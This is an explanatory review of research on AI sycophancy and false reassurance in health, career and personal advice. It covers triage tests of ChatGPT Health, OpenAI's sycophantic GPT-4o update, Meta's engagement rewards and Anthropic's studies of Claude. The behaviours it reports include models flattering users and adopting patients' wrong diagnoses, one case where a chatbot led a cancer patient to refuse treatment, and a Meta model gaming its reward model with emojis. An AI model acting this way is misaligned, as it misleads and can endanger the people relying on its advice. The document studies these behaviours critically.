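OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues were testing how well it judged urgency (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote two versions of each of 30 cases, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood test results. They then made 16 variants of each version by changing the patient's race and gender, adding obstacles to getting care, or mentioning that a friend or relative had played the symptoms down. This produced 960 answers.

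ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, and three doctors used medical guidelines to decide which level was right. Half of the cases were borderline, with two acceptable answers. The table shows the results for the other half.

| Correct advice | Number of answers | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35.2% | — | 64.8% |
| See a doctor in the next few weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
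| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | — |

The emergency figure measures under-triage, or advising less urgent care than the patient's condition requires. It comes from only two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. When Ramaswamy and colleagues later added four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department all 128 times. A reviewer for the journal objected that the figure of 960 answers overstated the size of the test, because most of the changes to each case hardly affected the advice.

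Some of the wrong answers sound like false reassurance. One described an asthma patient's ability to talk in full sentences as "reassuring". Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a press release from the researchers' institution, states that the tool often recognised dangerous findings but "still reassured the patient". However, these answers also advised the patient to see a doctor within two days, and no real patient read them, so nobody knows whether they would have made anyone less worried.

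The errors about minor complaints are harder to explain as attempts to comfort the patient. A patient with a harmless problem would presumably like to hear that it is harmless, and that answer was correct. Yet ChatGPT Health gave overly urgent advice in 31 of 32 answers about a young adult with rectal bleeding, probably from haemorrhoids. Without test results, its advice was too urgent in 95.3% of the cases where the patient could safely stay at home, compared with 34.4% when it had them. Caution might explain these mistakes, but it wouldn't explain the asthma answers.

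Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the AI tends to give answers near the middle of the scale, perhaps because its training data contained fewer extreme cases. This tendency explains both kinds of error better than a preference for comfort does. The AI's stated confidence wouldn't have helped a patient spot the mistakes, since it averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones.

### When a relative says it's nothing

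The remarks by friends and relatives are the part of the experiment most relevant to reassurance. If a patient mentions that her husband thinks she is making a fuss, an assistant that aims to comfort her might agree with him. In the clear cases that needed a doctor within two days or sooner, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the advice was too relaxed in 13.4% of answers with such a remark and 17.9% of answers without one. The difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that the remarks made the advice more relaxed.

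The remark playing down the symptoms had a clear effect only in borderline cases. There, 13.3% of answers with the remark differed from the answer to the plain version of the case, compared with 3.3% of answers without it. Only 21 of the 40 changes were towards less urgent care, which the abstract describes as most of them, and eight of the 40 happened without the remark. Almost all the changed answers were still medically acceptable. The remark seems to have made the advice less stable without pushing it consistently towards reassurance.

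### The same patients in four formats

According to Pulse, a magazine for British family doctors, OpenAI responded that the test didn't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. The researchers had told the chatbot to use only the information in the message and to pick a single letter from A to D, even if it would normally ask a question first.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested whether these instructions mattered. They gave the plain versions of the same 60 case descriptions to six general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. (ChatGPT Health wasn't available in their region.) They presented each case in four formats with the same medical facts. Two formats kept the original wording, and two used a rewritten message that sounded more like a patient. In each pair, one format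 required the model to answer with a letter and the other let it answer in its own words.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable advice, all cases | Under-triage, emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Own words | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's | Own words | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

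The answers behind the 50% did convey urgency, although the figure looks like a replication of the original result. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check her glucose and ketones, see someone today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or she couldn't check them. Two AI judges, which sorted each written answer into one of the four levels, often classified this advice as "within 24–48 hours". When the models had to answer the same message with a letter, they chose the emergency department every time.

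An earlier version of the paper had blamed the lettered answer choices. Its experiment used new cases that AI models had written under a doctor's direction. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency option for an asthma patient in 25 attempts, but recommended emergency care all 25 times when it answered in its own words. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had concluded that natural conversation corrected the models' advice. They withdrew that as a general claim after the larger experiment, in which written answers scored slightly worse. Because the models generated a new answer for each format, the researchers also can't fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how the judges scored it.

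The 52% figure therefore isn't a good estimate of how often AI assistants miss emergencies. Even ChatGPT Health got only one of the four emergency descriptions wrong in their plain versions. The asthma problem is more persistent. When the description left out test results, the six models recommended the emergency department in at most a third of runs in any format. But a doctor who reviewed a sample of the answers didn't agree that this patient had to go there, so part of the disagreement is about what the right medical advice is.

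The answers the models wrote in their own words didn't show a bias towards reassurance either. Judges marked their advice as too urgent 170 times and not urgent enough 137 times. In about 60% of these answers, the decision to seek more urgent care depended on something the patient still had to check or report, and 37% asked a question. A test that stops after one message can't show whether the assistant would give the right advice once the patient replied.

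### When the patient insists

Tests in which the patient argues back show a clearer bias, but towards agreement. In the experiment by Manoranjan and colleagues, models adopted a simulated patient's wrong diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations. The rate depended on how plausible the diagnosis was, and was 32.1% when the patient proposed a disease similar to the real one. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which powered the free versions of two popular assistants, did better, at 10.7% and 15.7%. They also almost never accepted a disease the researchers had made up, whereas Gemma 3, a smaller model from Google, did so half the time.

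The patient's manner also affected how often models gave in. They gave in most often, in 43% of conversations, to patients who described their case as rare and complained that doctors had dismissed them for years. For the other three types, including the anxious patient and the one avoiding a serious diagnosis, the averages were between 12.6% and 21.9%. All four types argued for the same range of wrong diagnoses, so the difference came from how they argued.

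The models changed their leading diagnosis in 65% of conversations where patients expressed doubt but didn't suggest a disease. This is closer to giving in to a dissatisfied customer than to offering reassurance, and it can frighten patients as easily as calm them. Manoranjan and colleagues describe an elderly man with leukaemia whose AI convinced him that he had a rare complication and that his oncologist's treatment would make it worse. He refused the treatment until it was too late, and he died of the cancer.

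A model can also go along with a false belief that it has the knowledge to correct. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, sent five models requests that treated two names for one drug as two different drugs. For example, a request might ask why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, a brand of acetaminophen. Although earlier tests had shown that the models could match such names almost perfectly, three OpenAI models from the GPT-4 family complied with all 50 requests.

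This kind of agreement was fairly easy to reduce. When Chen and colleagues told the models they could refuse and should first recall facts about the drugs, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused 94% of the requests and gave the right reason. After training on 300 examples of refusals, GPT-4o mini refused 100% of requests about a separate set of cancer drugs, up from 12%, with little change in its general test scores. But the trained model complied with only 15 of 20 reasonable requests. These models are now old, and the experiment didn't involve worried patients, but it shows that a model can have the right information and still not use it to contradict the user.

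### What people do with medical answers

Real people create problems that simulated patients don't. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what they would do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home. For most people in the last group, that meant a web search or their own knowledge.

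When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the three models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. People who weren't assigned a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often as those who were, and were better at naming relevant conditions.

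Participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was. Chatbot users didn't underestimate it more than the others did, as they should have if the chatbots had falsely reassured them. GPT-4o's users underestimated it slightly less, though that difference wasn't statistically significant. The participants were only imagining the symptoms, so the experiment can't show what happens when someone badly wants to hear that nothing is wrong.

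Much of the difficulty came from how users and chatbots communicated. In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message left out important information. Some users asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which can lead the chatbot to discuss a harmless explanation. In the worst example, two people sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

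The second answer would be dangerously reassuring, but nothing suggests that a tendency to please users caused it. Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI models playing the patients. These simulated patients did better than the human participants, and their results only weakly predicted which scenarios people would find hard. Rates of agreement measured with simulated patients may also be a poor guide to real conversations.

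### Asking again and again

For some people, reassurance is part of the problem. *Cyberchondria* is compulsive searching for health information that leaves the searcher more anxious, and people with obsessive–compulsive disorder may also seek reassurance about the same fear many times. A chatbot can provide it every time they ask. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* gives the example of someone who asks whether touching a door handle could have given them HIV. A therapist would try to arrange experiences that contradict the fear. A sycophantic chatbot might treat the fear as reasonable, list some very unlikely ways it could come true, and add soothing words. That answer would both agree with the patient and comfort them, while helping the fear persist.

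This argument is plausible, but it is based on clinical theory, not on findings about chatbots. *Generative AI, cyberchondria, and digital health inequality* concludes that there is no direct evidence yet that generative AI causes cyberchondria, or compulsive health searching. *Alexithymia and Cyberchondria*, a review of research on cyberchondria and difficulty identifying one's own emotions, found no study that had examined chatbots directly.

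In the Polish survey *Generative AI use before medical visits*, people who trusted AI more tended to report a smaller increase in anxiety, with a correlation of −0.54. People may have found the answers more reassuring because they trusted them, or people whom the AI frightened may have decided not to trust it. The survey measured trust and anxiety at the same time, with one question each, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. A better study would follow anxious users for several weeks and record how worried they felt, which a company's usage data would not show, as well as how often they asked again.

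### Twenty minutes of advice, two weeks later

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) followed up with participants after they talked to an AI. The researchers, most of whom worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute, recruited 2,302 people broadly representative of the British population. Each person chose health, careers or relationships and answered questions about that topic. Most then discussed a problem of their own with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. The researchers randomly varied whether the AI was instructed to emphasise safety, to give specific advice, and to use personal information about the participant.

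A control group, also chosen at random, talked to GPT-4o about a hobby or interest instead. Talking to a friendly chatbot might improve people's mood whatever the subject, so this comparison helps separate that effect from any benefit of advice on a personal problem.

Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem reported following the AI's advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group. Giving the AI personal information raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%. People weren't noticeably more careful when more was at stake. More than 60% followed advice that an AI grader had rated as high-stakes, and 62% of those with the most severe problems followed the advice.

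People who followed the advice did not necessarily benefit from it. Luettgau and colleagues combined questionnaires on anxiety, depression, sleep, mood and other matters into a single well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than those who had talked about a hobby. By the follow-up, the two groups' scores no longer differed, and both groups gave similar answers when asked whether the advice they followed had made them feel better.

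The questionnaires measured anxiety, so this is better evidence about reassurance than most AI experiments. About 6% to 8% of participants had become clearly more anxious or depressed by the follow-up, and the rate was similar in every group. There was therefore no sign that talking about a problem brought more lasting relief than talking about a hobby. But the questionnaires asked about anxiety in general, and someone could become less worried about a particular mole or job interview without their score changing.

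The trial also had no group assigned to have no conversation or to talk to a human adviser, so it can't establish whether AI advice is better than either. Participants reported their own behaviour, and some may have claimed to have followed advice because they thought the researchers hoped they had. An extra AI filter replaced potentially harmful messages before anyone saw them. Without it, 22 participants would have received at least one such message.

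The trial didn't vary how agreeable the AI was, but Luettgau and colleagues had another AI rate each conversation for sycophancy. The overall rating didn't predict whether people followed the advice. In a later exploratory analysis, people were more likely to follow advice from conversations that contained more flattery. Flattery may be persuasive, or people who invite flattery may also be more likely to take advice.

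### Careers, and the trouble with encouragement

People who had discussed their careers were less likely to follow the advice than those who had discussed their health (64.8% compared with 73.0%). The trial didn't measure whether the career advice was good or whether those who followed it got better jobs. It also can't show how GPT-4o would have responded to someone determined to resign and start a hopeless business.

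Research on job seekers suggests what good career advice would have to do. *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases* (Crépon, Frot and Gaillac, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 52,465 people registered with the French public employment service. The experiment didn't involve a chatbot, and it concentrated on people who were too pessimistic. They underestimated their chances of finding work, thought that searching harder would achieve little, and were willing to accept low pay. An assistant that simply agreed with them would have confirmed their pessimism.

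The employment service instead encouraged some of them to search harder and aim for better-paid jobs in the occupations they were already considering, and told them what pay they could realistically expect. On average, they searched 0.9 hours more a week and raised the lowest wage they would accept by 1.9%. Among those who had been searching least, the chance of finding work rose by 2.9 percentage points. Among those with the lowest wage demands, the chance of getting a job that paid more than their original minimum rose by 5.3 percentage points.

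The encouragement was based on evidence and seems to have helped, but it may not have worked by reassuring people. The job seekers' beliefs hardly changed, and the experiment didn't measure worry. Only people who were searching less than the suggested amount increased their effort, and only those asking for less than the suggested pay raised their demands. Crépon and colleagues conclude that the messages gave people a target rather than correcting their pessimism.

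The experiment provides less evidence about people who are too optimistic, because job seekers whose beliefs were favourable or accurate received suggestions of related occupations rather than a warning about their prospects. They sent 11% more applications to advertised jobs, but the researchers detected no increase in their chances of finding work. Crépon and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Banerjee and Sequeira in which contact with the labour market led initially optimistic people to lower their ambitions. The experiment did not test whether a frank adviser could achieve the same before people wasted months on unsuitable applications.

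Encouragement can also prolong unemployment. In a German study by Altmann and colleagues that Crépon and colleagues discuss, job seekers who received information about wages held out for higher pay and took longer to find work. A chatbot that tells people to wait for a better offer could help someone who is discouraged but keep someone who is confident out of work for longer. Crépon and colleagues had surveys and employment records to help them tell these people apart. A chatbot may have only the user's account, which is likely to reflect the excessive pessimism or optimism that the advice should correct.

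## What AI companies have observed in deployed assistants

AI companies can see how millions of people rate an assistant's answers and whether those people return the next day, and they choose how much of this to publish. OpenAI explained its most notorious sycophantic update after users complained. Meta described how it made its chatbots more engaging, and Anthropic released a study of sycophancy when it announced that its latest models did better. These accounts cover agreement, ratings and use, but not whether users worried less, so they are only indirect evidence about reassurance.

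### An update that passed its tests

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Adding a reward based on user ratings can unintentionally encourage flattery. Suppose a frank answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the main reward but 2 points lower on user ratings. The frank answer's total score is 0.7 points higher if ratings make up 10% of the total, but 0.2 points lower if they make up 40%. OpenAI hasn't published its actual reward weights.

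OpenAI then had to choose which version to release. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had built many candidates, kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety, and tested those on some users. The standout was a version that staff called HH. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI's account confirms that the people who tried the update seemed to like it, but gives no figures for ratings or return visits.

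OpenAI says some staff who tested the model by hand felt that its behaviour was "slightly" off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and prolong conversations, and set up a discussion channel about sycophancy. OpenAI has some reason to describe the warnings as vague when explaining its mistake, and former employees may remember them as clearer than they were. In both accounts, OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, and good results with users outweighed the testers' doubts.

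The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one user mockingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

The live test was a poor check on the training because user satisfaction had shaped both the training and the choice of candidate model. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups should do well in a test that counts them, whether or not its advice has improved.

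The episode is weaker evidence that users like flattery, because HH differed from its predecessor in several ways and people may have come back for its better memory. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's study slightly preferred the less sycophantic assistant when only the instructions differed. According to OpenAI, the update also validated doubts, fuelled anger and reinforced negative emotions. These responses agree with users but do little to reassure them.

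The version that OpenAI restored, which staff called GG, was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Users forced the company to reverse a large increase in sycophancy within days, but the smaller increase before it stayed in place. HH's live test probably compared it with GG. If so, the test could show only which of two overly agreeable models people preferred.

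In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Tracking long-term satisfaction might catch flattery that becomes annoying after a week, but not necessarily bad advice, since clients of expensive fund managers can stay satisfied for years. In its fuller account, OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block models that behave badly even when users like them.

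### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and more willing to challenge delusional beliefs. Many users were angry. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, the company reversed the decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for the old model. Some of the anger had little to do with GPT-4o's personality. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* notes that the change had disrupted some people's work.

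When OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o for good that February, it acknowledged that some subscribers had preferred the model's "conversational style and warmth". Small (2026) reports that more than 21,000 people signed a petition to save it, and one woman told the BBC that she was in tears over losing her AI husband. The campaign's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust".

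By then only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day. Fortune (2026) puts this at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries write of hundreds of millions a day, so the real number may be several times higher. Inertia can't explain these users' choice, because they had to select the old model deliberately. It may explain much of the other 99.9%, who got a newer model by default. The protests therefore show that a small group was strongly attached to an agreeable assistant. They don't show how many others would have picked it in a fair comparison, or whether its advice had helped or harmed the people who missed it.

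OpenAI says that feedback from this small group directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose a friendlier style and adjust the assistant's warmth. A user who asks for a kinder tone may still want frank advice, but the warmer models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained were also less accurate, so changing the tone may also affect the advice.

OpenAI was also worried about losing customers. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees. An attached memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Companies can pursue such a goal without flattering anyone. Newsday reported that Altman later declared a "code red" and called for improvements in speed, reliability and personalisation.

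Frequent use isn't a reliable sign that ChatGPT is helping. OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement" and argues that people return to ChatGPT because it is useful, which must often be true. But when its researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people for a month, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because lonely or distressed people used it more.

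### What a thumbs-up meant at Meta

Meta has published more detail about user signals than OpenAI, though for a product that isn't meant to give advice. People use its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger mainly for entertainment and companionship. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the characters over 15 versions. The paper reports percentage gains in engagement without giving the starting levels, and it doesn't test whether the characters gave good advice.

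The main reward came from trained annotators, who compared two responses and picked the more engaging one. Nie and colleagues also built models that predicted what real users would do, such as give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. In a small study, these two predictions mostly agreed with the annotators' reward model about which version was better. But the team judged such predictions unsuitable as a direct training reward because they contained four biases that a chatbot could exploit.

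Users tended to rate the final answer and not the clarifying questions before it, so the thumbs-up predictor favoured long answers over questions. A good adviser would ask the 63-year-old investor when she needs her money before recommending anything, so a reward that discourages such questions would be a serious fault in an advice product.

The second bias arose because people often gave a thumbs-up as they were leaving, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night. The predictor therefore learned to associate pleasantries and flattery with approval. Nie and colleagues link this to the sycophancy that OpenAI had found in ChatGPT.

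Ratings also varied with the activity. For example, romantic role-play and image-making had different balances of positive and negative ratings, so the predictor could predict ratings well from the activity alone. If people asking about headaches rated more generously than people asking about debts, a health answer could score higher than a better answer about money.

The predictor gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation. A poor answer to an already happy user could score higher than a good answer to an annoyed one.

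The bias at the end of conversations suggests that ratings can produce flattery even if users don't want it. Users may be rating the help they got earlier in the conversation, while the model learns from the compliment at the end. The experiments in which users didn't prefer extra sycophancy therefore don't rule out this problem.

Meta decided to use the predictions only to help choose which responses the chatbot learns to imitate. For each message, a model writes several possible responses and the reward model ranks them, with predicted thumbs-ups and continued conversations counting as extra scores. The best response joins the examples for the next round of training if its score is high enough. Because the chatbot isn't trained directly to raise these scores, it has less opportunity to learn tricks that do so.

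The team's caution came partly from a failure with version 12. A reward model trained on conversations with the public scored it above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons, well above the usual 50% to 65%. A second, trained on conversations with internal testers, scored it higher in only 43.7%. In the live test, among people who used the characters, those with version 12 used them 2.9% less than those with the earlier version. Version 12 had learned to score well on the first reward model, partly by using many more emojis, without pleasing users. The team now aims for a win rate of about 60% and treats anything above 65% as a warning.

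This safeguard protects engagement, not accuracy. The annotators still choose the more engaging response, and Meta judges each new version by how much people use it. Version 14 raised the measure of how often people engaged by 8.8% and the measure of how much they did when they engaged by 11.2%. False comfort that brought users back would have counted as a success in these tests. The share of responses with a positive tone also rose from about 45% to 60% over the 15 versions. Nie and colleagues report this as an improvement but don't say whether the positive responses were justified.

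Some of the characters' other abilities declined. Version 7 scored 50.5% on a difficult mathematics test, compared with 68.0% for the general-purpose Llama model of the same size. Training on casual chat could easily make a model worse at mathematics, so the lower score isn't good evidence that pleasing users makes advice less accurate.

### How Claude's users rated harmful conversations

In *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's researchers looked for a link between ratings and potential harm. They used AI classifiers to find conversations in which Claude might leave people with false beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or take over personal decisions. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, each kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one in a thousand. Moderate or severe cases made up about 5% of conversations about health and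 wellness, 8% of those about relationships, and less than 1% of those about software. When the risk was a false belief, Claude had most often agreed with something the user already thought. The study measured agreement and deference rather than reassurance.

The researchers also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. The share was also above average when the user seemed to have actually adopted a false belief. But it was well below average when the user seemed to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude wrote and then regretting it.

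This resembles the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, where ratings of the worse chatbot fell only after customers saw what they had bought. Claude's users also seem to have rated bad help lower once they noticed the harm, and someone who still holds a false belief hasn't noticed it. But this comparison is less controlled than an experiment. The classifier was designed to detect expressions of regret, so it would naturally pick out unhappy users, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a franker answer.

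Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and checked which ones the reward model scored highest. Selecting the highest-scoring answers didn't make harmful answers much more or less common. The reward model evidently didn't reflect users' apparent preference for such answers, but it did little to counteract it.

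Risky conversations became more common among rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Claude may have been drifting towards what users liked, people may have begun to confide in it more, or different people may have been leaving ratings. The researchers couldn't separate these explanations. Conlon and Schwardmann found no clear trend in the first replies of 102 models over roughly the same period.

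### Personal advice from Claude

Anthropic's guidance study, published in April 2026, has the best figures on everyday advice. The company took a million conversations from March and April, kept one per user, and found about 38,000 requests for personal guidance. Health and wellness accounted for 27% of these, careers for 26%, relationships for 12% and personal finance for 11%.

Anthropic had another AI judge whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept its position under pressure, gave only deserved praise and spoke frankly. Examples of failure include telling someone that resigning tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call". The measure mainly covers agreement. It might also catch answers that hide bad news to spare someone's feelings, but Anthropic doesn't count those separately.

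Claude was sycophantic in 9% of guidance conversations. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality, where Claude sometimes made the predictions users hoped to hear, according to ThePrint's *Asking Claude for health or legal tips?* (2026). Spirituality had about a third as many conversations as relationships. These figures imply that the two topics together produced about half of all sycophantic conversations. Even if all the others had been about health, careers or money, the average rate across those three topics would have been about 7%, and it was probably closer to 5%.

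Those rates are much lower than the rates in tests designed to measure sycophancy. *FIGS* (2026), a benchmark of longer conversations, found failure rates of 56% on work and careers and 40% on health, finance and law, averaged over eight models. The two studies' results don't necessarily conflict, because most real users don't behave like the characters in a benchmark and the studies defined failure differently.

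Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users pushed back, compared with 9% where they didn't. Users pushed back in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% for other topics, and Anthropic suggests that this helps to explain the high rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations. It can't explain much, because if pushback adds 9 percentage points to the chance of sycophancy, six more such conversations in every hundred would raise the rate by only about half a point. Anthropic also suggests that Claude is given only one side of the story. This explanation seems more promising, and it would also apply when someone complains about a boss or a doctor.

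A low rate of sycophancy doesn't mean the advice was good, and the study didn't check whether the advice was correct or what people did with it. ThePrint reports that the study rated 81% of the health questions and 80% of the financial ones as high-stakes. Anthropic says in its summary that Claude "appropriately acknowledges its limits" in such areas, but according to ThePrint, Claude did so in only 72% of the conversations with very high stakes.

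Anthropic then tried to reduce sycophancy about relationships, the topic with the most cases. It identified the ways users put pressure on Claude, such as criticising its first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail, and wrote artificial conversations that included them. During training, Claude wrote two responses to each conversation, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles, without using users' ratings.

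Claude Opus 4.7, one of the first models trained this way, was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved on other topics. These results come from a deliberately hard test, in which the model had to continue real conversations where earlier versions had been sycophantic, so they don't show that the rate halved in everyday use. Anthropic cautions that many things change between models, so it can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training. The choice of conversations may also have favoured the new model. If some were chosen because Opus 4.6 had given an unusually bad answer, even Opus 4.6 would probably have done better on a second attempt.

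In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked whether text messages they had written sounded anxious and clingy. An earlier model, Sonnet 4.6, changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 gave reassurance that the messages weren't clingy, but pointed out that the user had been describing anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. Anthropic chose the example itself and doesn't say whether the user felt better.

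## Whether disclosure corrects for biased advice

Telling clients about a bias is usually easier than removing it. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observed in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on advisers' conflicts of interest relies on disclosure. A human adviser might disclose a conflict, such as a commission on the fund they recommend. An AI company could disclose a training objective, such as tuning its assistant partly on users' ratings, or a measured tendency, such as how often the assistant sides with users who are wrong about their health.

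Researchers have often tested disclosure of conflicts, but have hardly tested the other two. Their experiments on human advisers mostly concern bias caused by money, and the AI experiments concern agreement or persuasion. One of the AI experiments also recorded whether users felt understood and cared for, the closest any of them came to measuring reassurance.

### When an adviser admits to a conflict

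Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested disclosure by having people estimate the value of a jar of coins. Estimators earned more for being accurate, and each got advice from someone who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, while others earned more when it was high. Only some of the estimators whose advisers gained from high estimates were told about this conflict of interest.

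Clients who knew about the conflict of interest still didn't discount the advice enough, and their advisers exaggerated more. Suppose the jar holds $20, and a conflicted adviser suggests $24 to a client who doesn't know about the conflict but $28 to one who does. If the informed client subtracts $3, she guesses $25, which is further from the truth than if she hadn't known about the conflict and had accepted $24.

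Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined two reasons why advisers exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest. Advisers may be trying to offset the discount they expect clients to apply, or may feel that it is acceptable to mislead a client who has been warned. Clients discounted biased advice better when they saw it next to unbiased advice. A chatbot has neither motive and doesn't change its answer because a disclosure banner appears above it. But if a company kept training it on ratings from users who had seen the banner, it could learn to persuade them despite the warning.

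Clients may also follow advice they distrust. Across six experiments, *The burden of disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that disclosure could lower trust in the advice while increasing the pressure to take it, because people felt obliged to help the adviser profit. *Insinuation Anxiety*, by the same researchers, describes another pressure, the worry that rejecting advice after a disclosure can look like an accusation. This worry was just as common when the conflict was small or the law required the disclosure, but it shrank when someone other than the adviser revealed the conflict. The pressure to comply also fell when clients could decide in private or change their minds later. Someone using a chatbot can usually do both, so this problem is probably smaller with AI.

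Disclosure can even increase trust. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, found that readers could take a blogger's disclosure as a sign of expertise, though less so if they thought about it. Sah, Fagerlin and Ubel (2016), in *Effect of physician disclosure of specialty bias on patient trust*, studied doctors who admitted to favouring their own specialty, as surgeons often favour surgery. Patients who heard this trusted the doctor's expertise more and were more likely to choose the treatment the doctor specialised in. This is the closest human parallel to an assistant admitting that it tends to be agreeable, because the doctors disclosed a tendency rather than a payment. It suggests that the admission might just make the assistant seem honest.

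Some laboratory experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that it works best when the experiment makes it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Real advisers often believe what they recommend, so a client who is watching for a liar won't suspect them. Many of the Canadian advisers who bought expensive funds for themselves seem to have believed their own advice.

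Disclosure laws may do more by changing how advisers behave. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* summarises research on laws that make drug companies' payments to doctors public. After Massachusetts passed one, doctors prescribed fewer antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins. They also prescribed fewer cheap generic versions, so it isn't clear that patients were better off. A federal law had little effect on average payments, but companies began paying more money to fewer doctors. In states that posted payments publicly, doctors who had accepted less than $100 received less, while those who had accepted more than $100 received more. Perhaps doctors thought only the larger payments were worth the embarrassment.

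Shorter forms don't necessarily help investors either. *Insinuation Anxiety* cites a 2009 study by Beshears, Choi, Laibson and Madrian as evidence that disclosure often fails to undo biased advice. They gave people either full fund prospectuses or the short summaries that American regulators had introduced, and found no evidence that the summaries changed which funds people chose. Even people investing for only a month didn't avoid funds with sales charges, which they had little chance of earning back in that time. These investors may have overlooked the charges or not understood them, and a shorter document doesn't solve either problem if readers don't know what to look for.

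### Whether users notice an AI taking their side

A warning is most useful if people can't see the bias for themselves. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who talked to the approving AI called it "objective" or "fair" in their written comments about as often as people who talked to the condemning one. In one of the later experiments, approval had a stronger effect on participants who considered the adviser more objective. In the small experiment by Bo and colleagues, 71% of the students noticed no difference between the agreeable chatbot and the correcting one.

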